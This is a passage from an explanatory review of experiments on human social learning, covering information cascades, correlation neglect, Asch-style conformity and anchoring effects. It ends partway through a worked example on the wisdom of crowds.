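Participants with more informative balls copied less, whatever the size of the lead, so people did take precision into account. But they copied too little when their ball was poor and only one guess opposed it, and too much when their ball was excellent and many guesses opposed it. Participants with the best balls would have done better without seeing the other guesses. They made the best choice 98 per cent of the time when they guessed first, but only 92 per cent of the time in later periods, even though the crowd usually agreed with their ball.

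Participants copied too much when the lead was long. The estimated gain from copying levelled off once the lead reached two, as the cascade model predicts, but participants became steadily more persuaded as the lead grew. Kübler and Weizsäcker had reported in 2005 that laboratory cascades become stronger as they get longer. This weakens the argument by Bikhchandani and colleagues that cascades are fragile, which depends on well-informed newcomers recognizing how little the crowd knows. About half of the well-informed newcomers in this experiment did not recognize this.

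The averages also hide large differences between individuals. March and Ziegelmeyer classified 32 per cent of unobserved participants as successful learners, 36 per cent as people who copied too much and 31 per cent as people who relied too much on their own ball. So a group's average behaviour can look nearly correct even if most members make errors, as long as the errors go in opposite directions.

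### Why people misread other people's choices

Random error is the simplest explanation for these mistakes, but it can't be the whole explanation. People may understand the situation and sometimes slip, especially when the options are nearly equal. Other people's choices are then less reliable evidence, which justifies some reluctance to copy. Both pooled analyses allow for this by using real behaviour to calculate the payoffs. People who only made random slips would still switch at a probability of 0.5 on average. Weizsäcker's method could have produced a higher figure by itself, but the corrected reanalysis also rejects 0.5.

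Another explanation is that people overweight their own signal because they think it is unusually good or that other people are bad at reading the signals they receive. Suppose Carol believes that Ann's and Bob's choices each have a precision of only 0.57, not 2/3. Together, those choices shift the odds by about 1.8 to 1, less than the 2 to 1 from her own ball, so she follows the ball.

Correlation neglect should produce the opposite error. Eyster and Rabin modelled people who treat each action as if it reflected only that person's private signal. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan take turns to state the odds that A is better, and each has a private signal that is right with probability 2/3. Ann's and Bob's signals favour A and the other two favour B, so the odds should end up even. Ann says 2 to 1 and Bob says 4 to 1, both correctly. Carol treats these statements as separate evidence, multiplies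 them to get 8 to 1, and halves that to 4 to 1 for her own signal. Dan multiplies 2, 4 and 4 to get 32 to 1 and halves that to 16 to 1 for his own signal. He ends up 94 per cent sure of A because he has counted Ann's signal four times and Bob's twice.

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, tested these two explanations against each other. Participants took turns to state what they believed a good was worth, after seeing their predecessors' statements and a private signal. Their answers showed how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence. The results fitted the overconfidence model, but not the correlation neglect or perfectly rational models. March and Ziegelmeyer, describing an earlier version of the study, explain that participants stated a belief both before and after seeing their private signal, which separates the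 effect of other people's statements from that of the signal. Early statements had no undue influence on later ones, and participants behaved as if they could interpret a signal better than the people before them.

There is also good evidence for correlation neglect, but from a different kind of experiment. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), documented the error. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found it in social learning by having four people act at a time, which is harder than a single queue. Suppose each person has a number and must state the total of all the numbers so far. The four people in round one each have a 1 and say "1". The four people in round two each have a 0, add the four 1s they have seen, and say "4". The correct total is still 4, but someone in round three who adds up all eight statements gets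 20. To get 4, they must add the round-two statements, which come to 16, and subtract the round-one total three times.

Participants rarely subtracted what earlier people had said (anti-imitation), and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else. In a single queue of stated beliefs, people can easily avoid double-counting by starting from the latest statement, which already includes all the earlier ones, and adding their own signal. This may be why Angrisani and colleagues found little correlation neglect in a single queue, while Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found a lot in groups of four.

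March and Ziegelmeyer's other three experiments separated the causes more directly by varying what participants learned from. Participants saw other people's balls in one experiment, the guesses of computer players they knew reasoned perfectly in another, and the guesses of other participants in the last. Those with excellent balls copied too much even when they could see the others' balls, and the error was worse when they saw the computer's guesses. This suggests that people have trouble both combining evidence and working out what a guess reveals. Participants with weak or medium balls learned quite well from short runs of computer guesses but relied too much on their own ball when the guesses came from people. They wrongly believed that other people gave little weight to their own balls.

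Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, measured this low opinion of others directly. They showed 600 people grids with 115 balls of one colour and 110 of another, and asked which colour was more common. Participants paid $1.25 for each correct answer were right 69 per cent of the time, and those paid 5 cents were right 63 per cent of the time. Another 393 people then estimated how accurate each group had been. Their first estimates averaged only 60 per cent for the better-paid group and 57 per cent for the other, and only 55 per cent of them thought that the better-paid group had been more accurate.

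The same 393 people also estimated the probability of a coin landing heads from the guesses of two earlier participants, one well paid and one badly paid. They weighted the better-paid person's guess as if its likelihood ratio were 1.6, when it should have been 2.2. If both guesses favour heads, the true probability is about 79 per cent, but the weights they used imply about 68 per cent. These weights closely match how accurate they said the others were. They seem to have combined the evidence reasonably well on average but underestimated its quality, although a regression of this kind cannot rule out that they also updated wrongly.

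### Watching others when nothing is hidden

When people guess in turn, the group loses the private signals of those who copy. Agranov and colleagues avoided this loss by making all the evidence public. Eight people tried to work out whether an urn contained six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Everyone received a new ball in each of 20 rounds and guessed the majority colour each time. At the end, the researchers paid $20 if a randomly chosen guess was correct and $5 if not. In one treatment participants saw everybody's past balls, and in another they also saw everybody's past guesses.

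The guesses add no evidence, because anyone can count the balls. Treating them as extra evidence would be correlation neglect. A perfect reasoner would do equally well in both treatments, choosing the right urn more than 99 per cent of the time by the last round. Participants fell well short of that in both treatments, but those who saw the guesses were right about 5 per cent more often on average and agreed with each other more.

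People made most of their mistakes when the red and green totals were close. In those cases, participants who saw only the balls chose the majority colour 73 per cent of the time, while those who also saw the others' guesses did so 79 per cent of the time. When the totals were far apart, they largely ignored the guesses. Each participant could learn from seven other people who had looked at the same balls. If each of the seven were right 73 per cent of the time in close cases and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Participants gained much less than this, and their errors can't have been fully independent once they were copying one another. Participants with high and low scores on a short intelligence test copied to a similar extent, and both groups benefited.

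A weakness of this comparison is that all 82 people who saw only the balls took part online, while half of the sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues compared the online and laboratory sessions with guesses and found no significant difference. In an earlier experiment with groups of two, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found no benefit from seeing the other person's guesses, perhaps because one other person can correct few mistakes.

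Agranov and colleagues also ran treatments in which the balls stayed private. People who saw the others' guesses did significantly better than people who saw only their own balls, even though it is difficult to infer the balls from the guesses. Groups of eight did better than groups of four when everything was public, but no better when only the guesses were visible. This fits a theoretical result by Harel and colleagues (2021), who showed that when people see each other's guesses but not the evidence behind them, there is a limit to how fast they can learn, however large the group.

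## Why do people go along with a group that is plainly wrong?

In the urn experiments, participants could not see the answer, so copying others often made sense. In other psychology experiments, participants could see the right answer, but many still repeated the wrong one that everyone else in the room gave. They may have taken the group's answer as evidence (informational influence) or wanted to avoid standing out (normative influence). To separate these explanations, experimenters have varied how clear the answer is, who hears the reply and the reward for answering correctly.

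### An unclear answer and an obvious one

A still point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, told participants that the light would move and asked them 100 times how far it went. The 19 people who did this alone each settled into their own range, with median estimates from about a third of an inch to almost 10 inches.

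Other participants judged the light in groups of two or three, calling out their estimates. In one pair, the partners' median estimates were 6.8 inches apart when each judged alone, 1.5 inches apart in their first session together and a third of an inch apart in their third. Pairs who began together agreed to within a tenth of an inch from the start. When they later judged alone, their medians were still less than three quarters of an inch apart.

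People in the dark room had no reason to trust their own eyes over anyone else's, so moving towards the others' estimates was a sensible use of weak evidence. They kept the group's estimate even when there was nobody left to please, which suggests that they believed it. Habit may also have played a part, since four people who only ever judged alone kept to much the same range over three sessions.

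Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, used a task with an obvious answer. A male student joined a group of seven to nine others and had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The lines stayed in view, and everyone answered aloud, with the student second to last. The others were confederates, secretly working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, they all named the same wrong line, which was between ¾ and 1¾ inches too long or too short.

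When 37 people judged the same lines without hearing anyone else, less than 1 per cent of their answers were wrong. Among 123 students who faced a wrong majority, the error rate was 36.8 per cent. Three in four of these students gave way at least once, 27 per cent gave eight or more wrong answers, and six gave a wrong answer every time. The other 29 never did. In a longer version, where the majority was wrong 36 times, the error rate was similar at 37.6 per cent. It did not rise significantly over time, and nobody who held out the first eight times gave way later.

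### Could the students have been reasoning correctly?

Asch knew the group was wrong because he had written its answers, but a student who had never heard of such experiments had good reason to trust seven people who agreed. Suppose the student believes that everyone misreads one comparison in a hundred, independently of everyone else, and that only two lines are in question. His own judgment gives odds of 99 to 1 for his line, but seven people naming the other line give odds of 99^7 to 1 for theirs. On these assumptions he should give up his answer, and the students who held out gave too much weight to their own signal, as people often do in urn experiments.

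The assumptions are doubtful, however. If six of the seven repeated what the first person said, all seven answers count as one piece of evidence and the odds are even. The student could also look at the lines again, which should make his chance of a mistake much smaller than one in a hundred.

In interviews, some of the students who gave way told Asch they thought the group was probably right because so many people agreed. Others still saw the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose the group openly, and a few did not realise they had given way.

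Students also gave way to the majority more often when their own evidence was weaker. In another version, 18 students compared two lines that differed by a quarter, a half or three quarters of an inch, while the majority called the longer line the shorter one. The error rates were 57, 33 and 26 per cent respectively. This fits Bayes' rule, but politeness could also explain it, because a small untruth is easier to tell than a large one.

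In Asch's best-known variation, described in Scientific American's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), participants followed the majority much less often when one other person gave the right answer. This is hard to explain by counting votes. If six people name one line and a seventh agrees with the participant, the count is still six to two, so the evidence for the majority's line should be overwhelming. Having an ally makes it less embarrassing to disagree, but it may also give the participant evidence that he has understood the task and that his eyes are working.

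### What people answer in private

People who believe the group is right should give its answer in private too, but people who are only being polite should not. Asch tested this with 14 students who arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the majority spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5 per cent, about a third of the rate in public but well above that of people judging alone. When the majority chose the line furthest from the right length, none of the 14 copied it, although that was the usual error in the public version.

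This suggests that most of the conformity depended on an audience, but the 12.5 per cent is an uncertain measure of honest belief. It may be too high, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. However, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* that a person who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group, which could make the figure too low.

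Deutsch and Gerard hid participants from one another more thoroughly. In their anonymous condition, four people sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that the lights on their panel showed the other three people's answers, but the experimenters controlled the lights. Participants faced a wrong majority 24 times, 12 of them after the lines had been taken away. They made 5.9 errors on average, compared with 7.1 for people who sat face to face with three confederates. Anonymity therefore removed only about a sixth of the errors, but each condition had just 13 people, and many of those behind partitions did not realise that nobody could identify their answers.

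In another version, the participants were still anonymous, but the experimenters told them that they were a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.5 out of 24. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence, and 7 of the 15 participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did without the team prize. But the prize was for accuracy, so copying a wrong answer hurt the team. The experiment also can't rule out that participants trusted the others' answers more because they expected people competing for a prize to look more carefully.

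The clearest sign that people were doing more than inferring the right answer from others came from those who wrote down their own answer before seeing the others'. They had the same evidence as people who wrote nothing down, but those who signed their answers and handed them in averaged only 2.5 errors face to face and 1.4 anonymously. Anonymous participants who wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would see averaged 3.9. People felt some pressure to stand by an answer once they had committed to it. Deutsch and Gerard also thought that the pad stopped people from misremembering what they had first seen.

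Sowden and colleagues measured informational and normative influence in the same people. Each participant matched the shade of a grey square to a scale from 0 to 100, alongside three confederates who were sometimes wrong by about 15 points. Everyone typed some answers and spoke others, so typing did not mark anyone as an outsider. Wrong confederates shifted typed answers by 1.5 points and spoken answers by 4.3, or about 10 and 29 per cent of the way to the group's answer. When only two confederates spoke, spoken answers shifted by 3.3 points. By this measure, normative influence (the extra 2.8 points in public) was larger than informational influence (the 1.5-point shift in typed answers), but the study had only 21 participants, all women, and the difference was not statistically significant.

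### Does paying for the right answer help?

Asch's students lost nothing by going along with the group, so they could easily be polite. If politeness was the main reason they conformed, rewarding accuracy should reduce conformity, but only when people can see the right answer. People who can't see it well should rely on the group more when accuracy matters more.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) showed 90 people a picture of a culprit and asked them to pick him out of a line-up after two confederates had named the wrong man. They told some participants that the test was important and that the most accurate 12 per cent would each receive $20. When the pictures were easy to see, these higher stakes cut the conformity rate from about a third, similar to Asch's result, to 15 per cent. When the pictures appeared so briefly that the task was hard, the higher stakes raised conformity from 35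 to 51 per cent. These figures are rough because each of the four conditions had only 22 or 23 people.

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's line experiment at the University of Bern with 202 usable participants, each seated with five confederates who gave wrong answers in six of ten comparisons. Without a reward for accuracy, participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, close to Asch's figure. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced this to 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader acknowledged in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) that larger payments might reduce conformity further, and that testing non-students would be useful.

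Other studies of payment disagree, as Franzen and Mader note in their review. Fujita and Mori found that conformity vanished when people were paid individually, but they had only ten participants in that condition. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and found that payment made them choose it more often. Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Trivia questions are often hard, and the most popular answer is evidence about which answer is correct, so people who want the money have reason to use it.

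Conformity in the line task is well established, though its size varies. Bond and Smith's review of 44 close replications found an average error rate of 25 per cent, and a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina found 35 per cent. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a textbook chapter, reports that conformity declined somewhat in North America after the 1950s.

The Bern participants also answered five yes-or-no political questions aloud, after the confederates had answered. On average, the share of participants who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had said yes than when they had said no. For example, 72 per cent agreed that trade unions should have more power after a unanimous yes, and 29 per cent after a unanimous no. The answers were public, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds and how many only changed what they said.

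### What is a public agreement worth as evidence?

People who agree out of courtesy make agreement less informative for everyone else. Suppose someone who can't see the lines in Asch's experiment hears a student agree with the group. Students almost always agreed when the group was right and, counting every error as agreement, about 37 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The student's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the group is right by about 2.7 (1/0.37). The factor would be about 8 if the student had answered in writing, and over 100 if he had judged alone.

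*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) models what happens when a whole crowd faces such a reward. People take turns endorsing one of two accounts of an event, as in the restaurant queue. Each person gains 1 for endorsing the true account. Endorsing one of the two, the favoured account, brings an extra gain *v*, such as applause or the protection of a career, whether or not it is true. A person should then endorse the rival account only if they think its probability is at least (1 + *v*)/2, which is 62.5 per cent when *v* is ¼.

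Suppose the accounts start out equally likely and no private signal has a likelihood ratio above 3. Without a reward, the crowd settles on the favoured account when the odds for it reach 3 to 1. That consensus is right 75 per cent of the time, and if the rival account is true, the crowd settles on the favoured one 25 per cent of the time. A reward of ¼ for choosing the favoured account lowers the required odds to 9 to 5. A consensus on it is then right 64 per cent of the time (9/14), and the chance of a false consensus when the rival is true doubles to 50 per cent. A consensus on the rival, which people reach despite the reward, is right 83 per cent of the time, up from 75 per cent.

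Everyone in the model knows the size of the reward for agreeing and allows for it, so nobody is fooled. Onlookers who don't know that the speakers gain by agreeing would trust the consensus too much.

These results hold when strong private signals are rarer than weak ones, but a larger reward can have the opposite effect when strong signals are common. In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, each person sees a test result that is 90 per cent accurate with probability 5/7 and 75 per cent accurate otherwise. If the reward is 3/7, people endorse the rival when they think it at least 71 per cent likely, so the first person endorses it even if their test favours it with only 75 per cent accuracy. If the first person instead endorses the favoured account, their test must have supported it, which is strong enough evidence to make everyone else follow.

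If the reward rises to 7/13, the threshold is 77 per cent, so the person with the 75 per cent result endorses the favoured account instead. A first endorsement of that account is then such weak evidence that the next person still uses their own test result. The chance of a false consensus on the favoured account falls from 16.3 to 15.6 per cent, and the reliability of a consensus on it rises from 85.7 to 86.3 per cent. A reward of ¾ reverses this small improvement.

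## How does an arbitrary number change an estimate?

An arbitrary number can change an estimate even though it is neither evidence nor embarrassing to contradict, as other people's answers may be. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

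Psychologists often express the strength of the pull as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. It is 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if their estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36, but it should have been 0 because the wheel's number was arbitrary. If each estimate was a weighted average of the wheel's number and what the person would have said otherwise, people gave the wheel's number 36 per cent of the weight and would have said about 34 per cent without it.

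According to a LessWrong forum discussion, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, the statistician Andrew Gelman has tried the question on his students. He gives them numbers on paper instead of spinning a wheel, and gets the same effect, though a smaller one.

### Anchors that people supply themselves

To show that people also anchor on their own unfinished calculations, Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students who multiplied the first four numbers would have reached 24 in the ascending order and 1,680 in the descending order, and neither group adjusted far enough from its starting point.

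The same error could explain some mistakes about probability. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red than on drawing a single red marble from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a 48 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the 90 per cent chance of a single success and adjust too little. Someone planning a project with seven stages, each 90 per cent likely to go well, would be too optimistic for the same reason.

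They also thought anchoring helps explain overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains the answer, the answer falls outside it about 30 per cent of the time in most studies. People may start from their best guess and not move far enough in either direction.

### How large is the effect?

To compare anchoring effects on different kinds of estimates, such as river lengths and prices, researchers use Hedges' g. It is the difference between two groups' average estimates, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of estimates within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, gives an average g of 0.825 across 2,601 measured effects. If estimates follow a bell curve, a g of this size means that a random person from the high-anchor group will give a higher estimate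 than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if anchoring had no effect.

The meta-analysis shows extensive publication bias, since studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't, but the average effect remains large after correction for it. The average is a poor guide to any one case because about 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the estimate, when people were paid and when researchers tried to counteract anchoring.

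Anchoring effects were also smaller or absent for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but are not asked to compare with anything, such as the number on a player's shirt. The blog Replication Index concludes that the evidence for incidental anchors can't be taken at face value because of publication bias. It discusses an analysis of 1,477 car sales that found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the number there had some connection with the bids. The evidence for anchoring is therefore much better when people have to consider the number as a possible answer.

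Anchors also affect what people will pay, but less strongly. In the usual experiment, participants say whether they would buy something at a given price and then name the most they would pay. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 such studies, including some in which people named the price they would accept to sell something or put up with something unpleasant. The average correlation between the anchor and the price named was 0.27 (a g of roughly 0.55), so the anchor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in prices. Early studies had reported larger effects. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* still found that anchoring generally held up across different procedures and groups of participants.

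It is hard to tell from comparing studies whether payment reduces anchoring, because studies that pay participants also differ from the rest in other ways. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31 in studies without payment for honest answers and 0.16 in studies where at least one of each participant's decisions counted for real money. This difference was no longer distinguishable from chance once they accounted for other features of the studies, such as the type of anchor.

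A better method is to assign people at random to different versions of the same experiment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* did this with 1,968 people and a preregistered plan, which the researchers recorded before collecting the data. Anchoring was stronger when the anchors were more extreme and when people had to do another mentally demanding task at the same time. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative about the answer and when people received help to resist it. Paying people or telling them whether the answer lay above or below the anchor had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that reported this experiment together with the meta-analysis, notes that the two agree on most of these points but not on payment. The experiment is the better evidence, so paying people probably does little to reduce anchoring.

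### Why do people stay close to the anchor?

Epley and Gilovich developed Tversky and Kahneman's idea of insufficient adjustment. In their version, people move away from the anchor step by step and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If any value from 25 to 45 per cent seems plausible, someone who starts at 10 will stop at 25 and someone who starts at 65 will stop at 45.

If adjusting away from an anchor takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres higher after the high numbers than after the low ones. This gap was 1,629 kilometres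 for people with two minutes for the task and 1,507 for people with no limit, a difference well within chance. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that people under time pressure may have adjusted faster.

In another of the four studies, people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line that showed the anchor, and an anchor 100 kilometres higher lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometres. An explanation of anchoring should also explain why the way people give their answers can reverse the effect.

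Other psychologists think that an anchor affects what people remember. Chapman and Johnson proposed that it makes people think of what the anchor and the thing being judged have in common, and makes the differences harder to recall. So a buyer who has just considered a high price for a flat would think of the view and be less likely to remember the noisy street. They tested the idea in five experiments. Mussweiler and Strack developed a similar theory called selective accessibility, which Röseler and colleagues consider falsified. One of the studies they cite, by Bahník, found that considering an anchor does not bring to mind examples associated with its value. The metastudy's results also fit selective accessibility less well than insufficient adjustment.

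An anchor might also change how large the numbers on a scale seem without changing people's idea of the object. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, by Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, illustrates this theory, called scale distortion, with the weight of a giraffe. A thousand pounds may seem reasonable at first but too much after someone has thought about 15 pounds. The best support for the theory is that an anchor changes answers on its own scale without changing related judgements on similar scales. If people had come to think of the giraffe as smaller, the related judgements should have changed too. However, Bahník reported in 2021 that anchoring can occur without scale distortion.

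Lewis and colleagues argue that people avoid large adjustments because they feel extreme. In one of their seven studies, people forecast the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. Each person could adjust the prediction up or down by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number. Among people with a limit of 6 points, 44 per cent adjusted by the full 6, while 57 per cent of those with a limit of 15 adjusted by at least 6. The bonus rules gave the first group more reason to adjust by 6. A forecast won if it was as close to the final score as the person's limit allowed, so a forecast at the 6-point limit also won whenever the score was beyond it.

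In another version, everyone saw the same numbers on the screen and only the available buttons differed. The effect remained, so people were not just anchoring on the ends of the scale. A phone number gives no information about basketball, so letting it influence a forecast is an error, but staying near a good expert's prediction is sensible. These experiments don't show how much of the wheel's effect comes from a dislike of extremes.

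### Is it worth adjusting any further?

Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argues that people can make good use of limited time by ceasing to adjust an estimate while the anchor still affects it. In the paper's model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. They always accept a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accept one that makes it less plausible. With enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes the same amount of time while the benefit of further steps shrinks.

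Suppose someone's knowledge points to 30, but they start from an anchor of 50 and adjust in steps, each of which removes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. The first step brings the estimate 4 points closer, the second 3.2 and the third about 2.6. If the person would accept one extra point of error to avoid a step, they should stop after seven steps, with a gap of about 4 points left. If they would accept two, they should stop after four steps, about 8 points away. Given the effort of adjusting, the best estimate to give can therefore be one that is still biased towards the anchor.

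Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking people to predict when someone would catch a bus. Participants saw the timetable, the time the person reached the stop and ten earlier departures. They lost points for each second of thinking in some rounds, and for each minute of error in some rounds. In one experiment they chose their own starting point, and in another they first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far participants moved from their estimated starting point towards the correct answer.

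| What cost points | Own starting point | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted further from the anchor when errors were penalized more heavily and less far when time was. The percentages exaggerate the bias, because even the best possible forecasts of a random delay would vary less than the delays do, and the calculation counts that difference as insufficient adjustment. This does not explain the differences between the rows.

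Röseler and colleagues doubt that these results concern anchoring in the usual sense, because the task is so different from the standard one, and point out that the experiments were not preregistered. However, the metastudy's finding that mental load strengthens anchoring suggests that adjustment does take effort. Some version of adjustment looks like the best explanation, but no theory accounts for the whole range of results. Even if Lieder is right about when to stop adjusting, that does not show that it is sensible to start from a random number, such as one from a wheel of fortune.

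### Why anchors are stronger when the answer is vague

The more values a person finds plausible, the more an anchor can affect their estimate. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2022) distinguished anchoring bias, the tendency to favour values near the anchor, from noise, the scatter in people's judgements. Earlier studies had often conflated the two. They argued that an anchoring effect, the measured difference between groups, requires the bias, while noise determines how large the effect is.

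To vary the noise, researchers used scalar variability, a known feature of perception that makes impressions of large quantities less exact than impressions of small ones. Suppose a person who sees 20 dots finds any number from 16 to 24 plausible, and a person who sees 200 dots finds any number from 160 to 240 plausible. If people in both cases stop at the first plausible value they reach, those who start from a low anchor and those who start from a high one will end up 8 dots apart in the first case and 80 in the second.

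In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects were larger when people judged larger quantities. This held for familiar judgments, such as the most they would pay for doughnuts or hotels, and for new ones, such as the number of dots in a picture. Experimenters are therefore more likely to miss anchoring if they test it with doughnut prices than with hotel prices, which may explain why some anchoring studies don't replicate.

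Noise without bias should only make answers more scattered. People who choose at random between 160 and 240 will average 200 whether they have just seen a high number or a low one. Lee and Morewedge tested this by comparing relevant and irrelevant anchors, and found that noise amplified an existing bias but did not produce anchoring effects by itself. This matters for groups because averaging many estimates removes much of the scatter but not a bias that everyone shares, for example because they all heard the same first speaker.

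Knowledge should have the opposite effect to noise, because it narrows the range of plausible answers. In the metastudy, people who thought they knew more about a question were less anchored. Lieder cites a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues in which knowledgeable people were immune to anchoring, although in a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale expertise only reduced it.

Giving an anchor more weight when one's own impression is vague can be correct. Suppose a buyer's own valuation of a hotel room is typically wrong by *s* dollars, and the price that another guest paid is typically wrong by *a* dollars as a guide to the same value. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the buyer should give the other guest's price this share of the weight:

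weight on the anchor = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

If *a* is 40, the weight should be about 6 per cent when *s* is 10 and 50 per cent when *s* is 40. A random number gives the buyer no information, which is equivalent to an infinite *a*, so its weight should be zero however unsure the buyer is.

### When is it reasonable to use the anchor?

People seldom choose numbers at random in ordinary conversation. If a colleague asks whether a repair will cost more than £5,000, the question suggests that £5,000 is a possible price, and Lieder argues that someone who knows little about repairs should treat that number as a clue. A forecaster who starts from last month's figure is also using evidence. Out of habit, participants in an experiment may assume that the experimenter chose the number for a reason.

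The river experiment by Röseler and colleagues shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose a participant thinks that any length from 1,000 to 5,000 kilometres is equally likely. They should expect 3,500 kilometres if told only that the river is longer than 2,000, and 2,500 if told only that it is shorter than 4,000. Taken literally, the hint with the lower number should therefore lead to the higher estimate. Participants instead gave higher estimates after the hint with the higher number, which makes sense if they thought the numbers had been chosen to be fairly close to the truth. They would have been roughly right, because the numbers were half or twice the true lengths. Some of the very large anchoring effect therefore probably came from good reasoning.

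Experimenters can rule out this explanation by using an obviously random number, such as the last two digits of the participant's own social security number. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between anchor and price in studies with openly random anchors, 0.28 when the experimenter gave a number without explaining it, and 0.42 when the number had some relevance, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid. People distinguish between better and worse clues, and some of what researchers count as anchoring is a fair response to information. But a random number should have no correlation with price, so the 0.21 correlation reflects an error in participants' judgment.

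### Are some people easier to anchor than others?

Studies of whether anchoring is related to intelligence, narcissism and other traits have produced contradictory results. One reason may be that their tests cannot identify who is easily anchored. If susceptibility were a stable trait, people who stayed close to the anchor on one question would tend to do so on others. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports an average correlation between questions of only about 0.13, across 41 studies with 9,825 participants.

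A test with more questions is more reliable, but the typical study had six. By the standard formula, six questions with this correlation give a reliability of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching the usual minimum of 0.7 would take 17 questions. In the few studies with higher correlations, the people who seemed most susceptible were mostly people who gave higher numbers in general, often because the study had used only high anchors or only low ones.

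Anchoring can have a large average effect even if people don't differ consistently in how susceptible they are, so these results don't cast doubt on anchoring itself. Röseler and colleagues suggest that anchoring may affect everyone about equally, or that a person's susceptibility may change quickly. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) brought together 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people and reported no evidence that susceptibility is a trait. A firm that wanted to keep easily anchored people off its valuation team would have no good way to identify them.

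## Does a group judge better or worse when its members see each other's estimates?

When someone in a meeting reads out an estimate, the number can act as an anchor for everyone who has not yet spoken. It also contains evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so the others should usually move some way towards it. People who do this tend to become more accurate individually, but the average of the group's estimates can improve, get worse or stay the same.

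### Why an average beats its typical member

An average can be close to the truth when every individual is far from it, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. An identity shows by how much:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much people disagree. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call it the group's diversity. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of estimates, even if people are biased or have copied one another. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the group's average can't exceed the average of the members' squared errors.

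Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The table shows their original estimates, their estimates after everyone moves halfway to the group's average, and their estimates if the person who said 140 speaks first and the other three move halfway to that number.

| Situation | Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
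| Nobody has moved | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 105 | 750 | 725 | 25 |
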